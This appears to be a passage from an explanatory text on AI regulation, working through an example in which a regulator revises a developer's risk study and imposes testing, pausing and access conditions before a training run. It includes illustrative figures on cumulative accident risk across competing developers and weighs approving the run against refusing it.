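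The draft has all five faults, so the reviewer sends it back and asks for the change since 2021, which is six points. The revised study must also include the other four runs, whose plans the regulator supplies as a combined figure. The study then reports a total accident risk of 2 to 10 per cent before any racing, and attributes up to 3.7 points to the example run if all four rivals cut their testing. The developer must remove the word "negligible" because it offers no evidence that its risk duplicates the others'.

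The regulator must turn the promise of strong safeguards into conditions. The developer will pause three times during training, test the finished model for twelve weeks, limit bulk access to the model's answers and report any fault that other companies may share. To reduce the pathogen risk, it will screen users who ask for help with dangerous biology, and an outside evaluator will measure how much of the one-point rise the screening removes. The regulator also requires the three rivals subject to its law to test their finished models for at least twelve weeks.

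If the fifth developer, which is abroad, still cuts its testing to six weeks, the total risk is about 6.3 per cent. Without conditions, and with all four rivals cutting their tests, it would have been 11.4 per cent. The example run's share falls from 3.7 percentage points to 1.4.

A total of 6.3 per cent is still high, and a government could reasonably refuse the run on these figures. Refusal would lower the total to about 4.9 per cent if the three domestic rivals kept to the minimum and the foreign developer went back to eight weeks of testing. The study should present both options to the minister, along with the approach to the foreign government that either would require.
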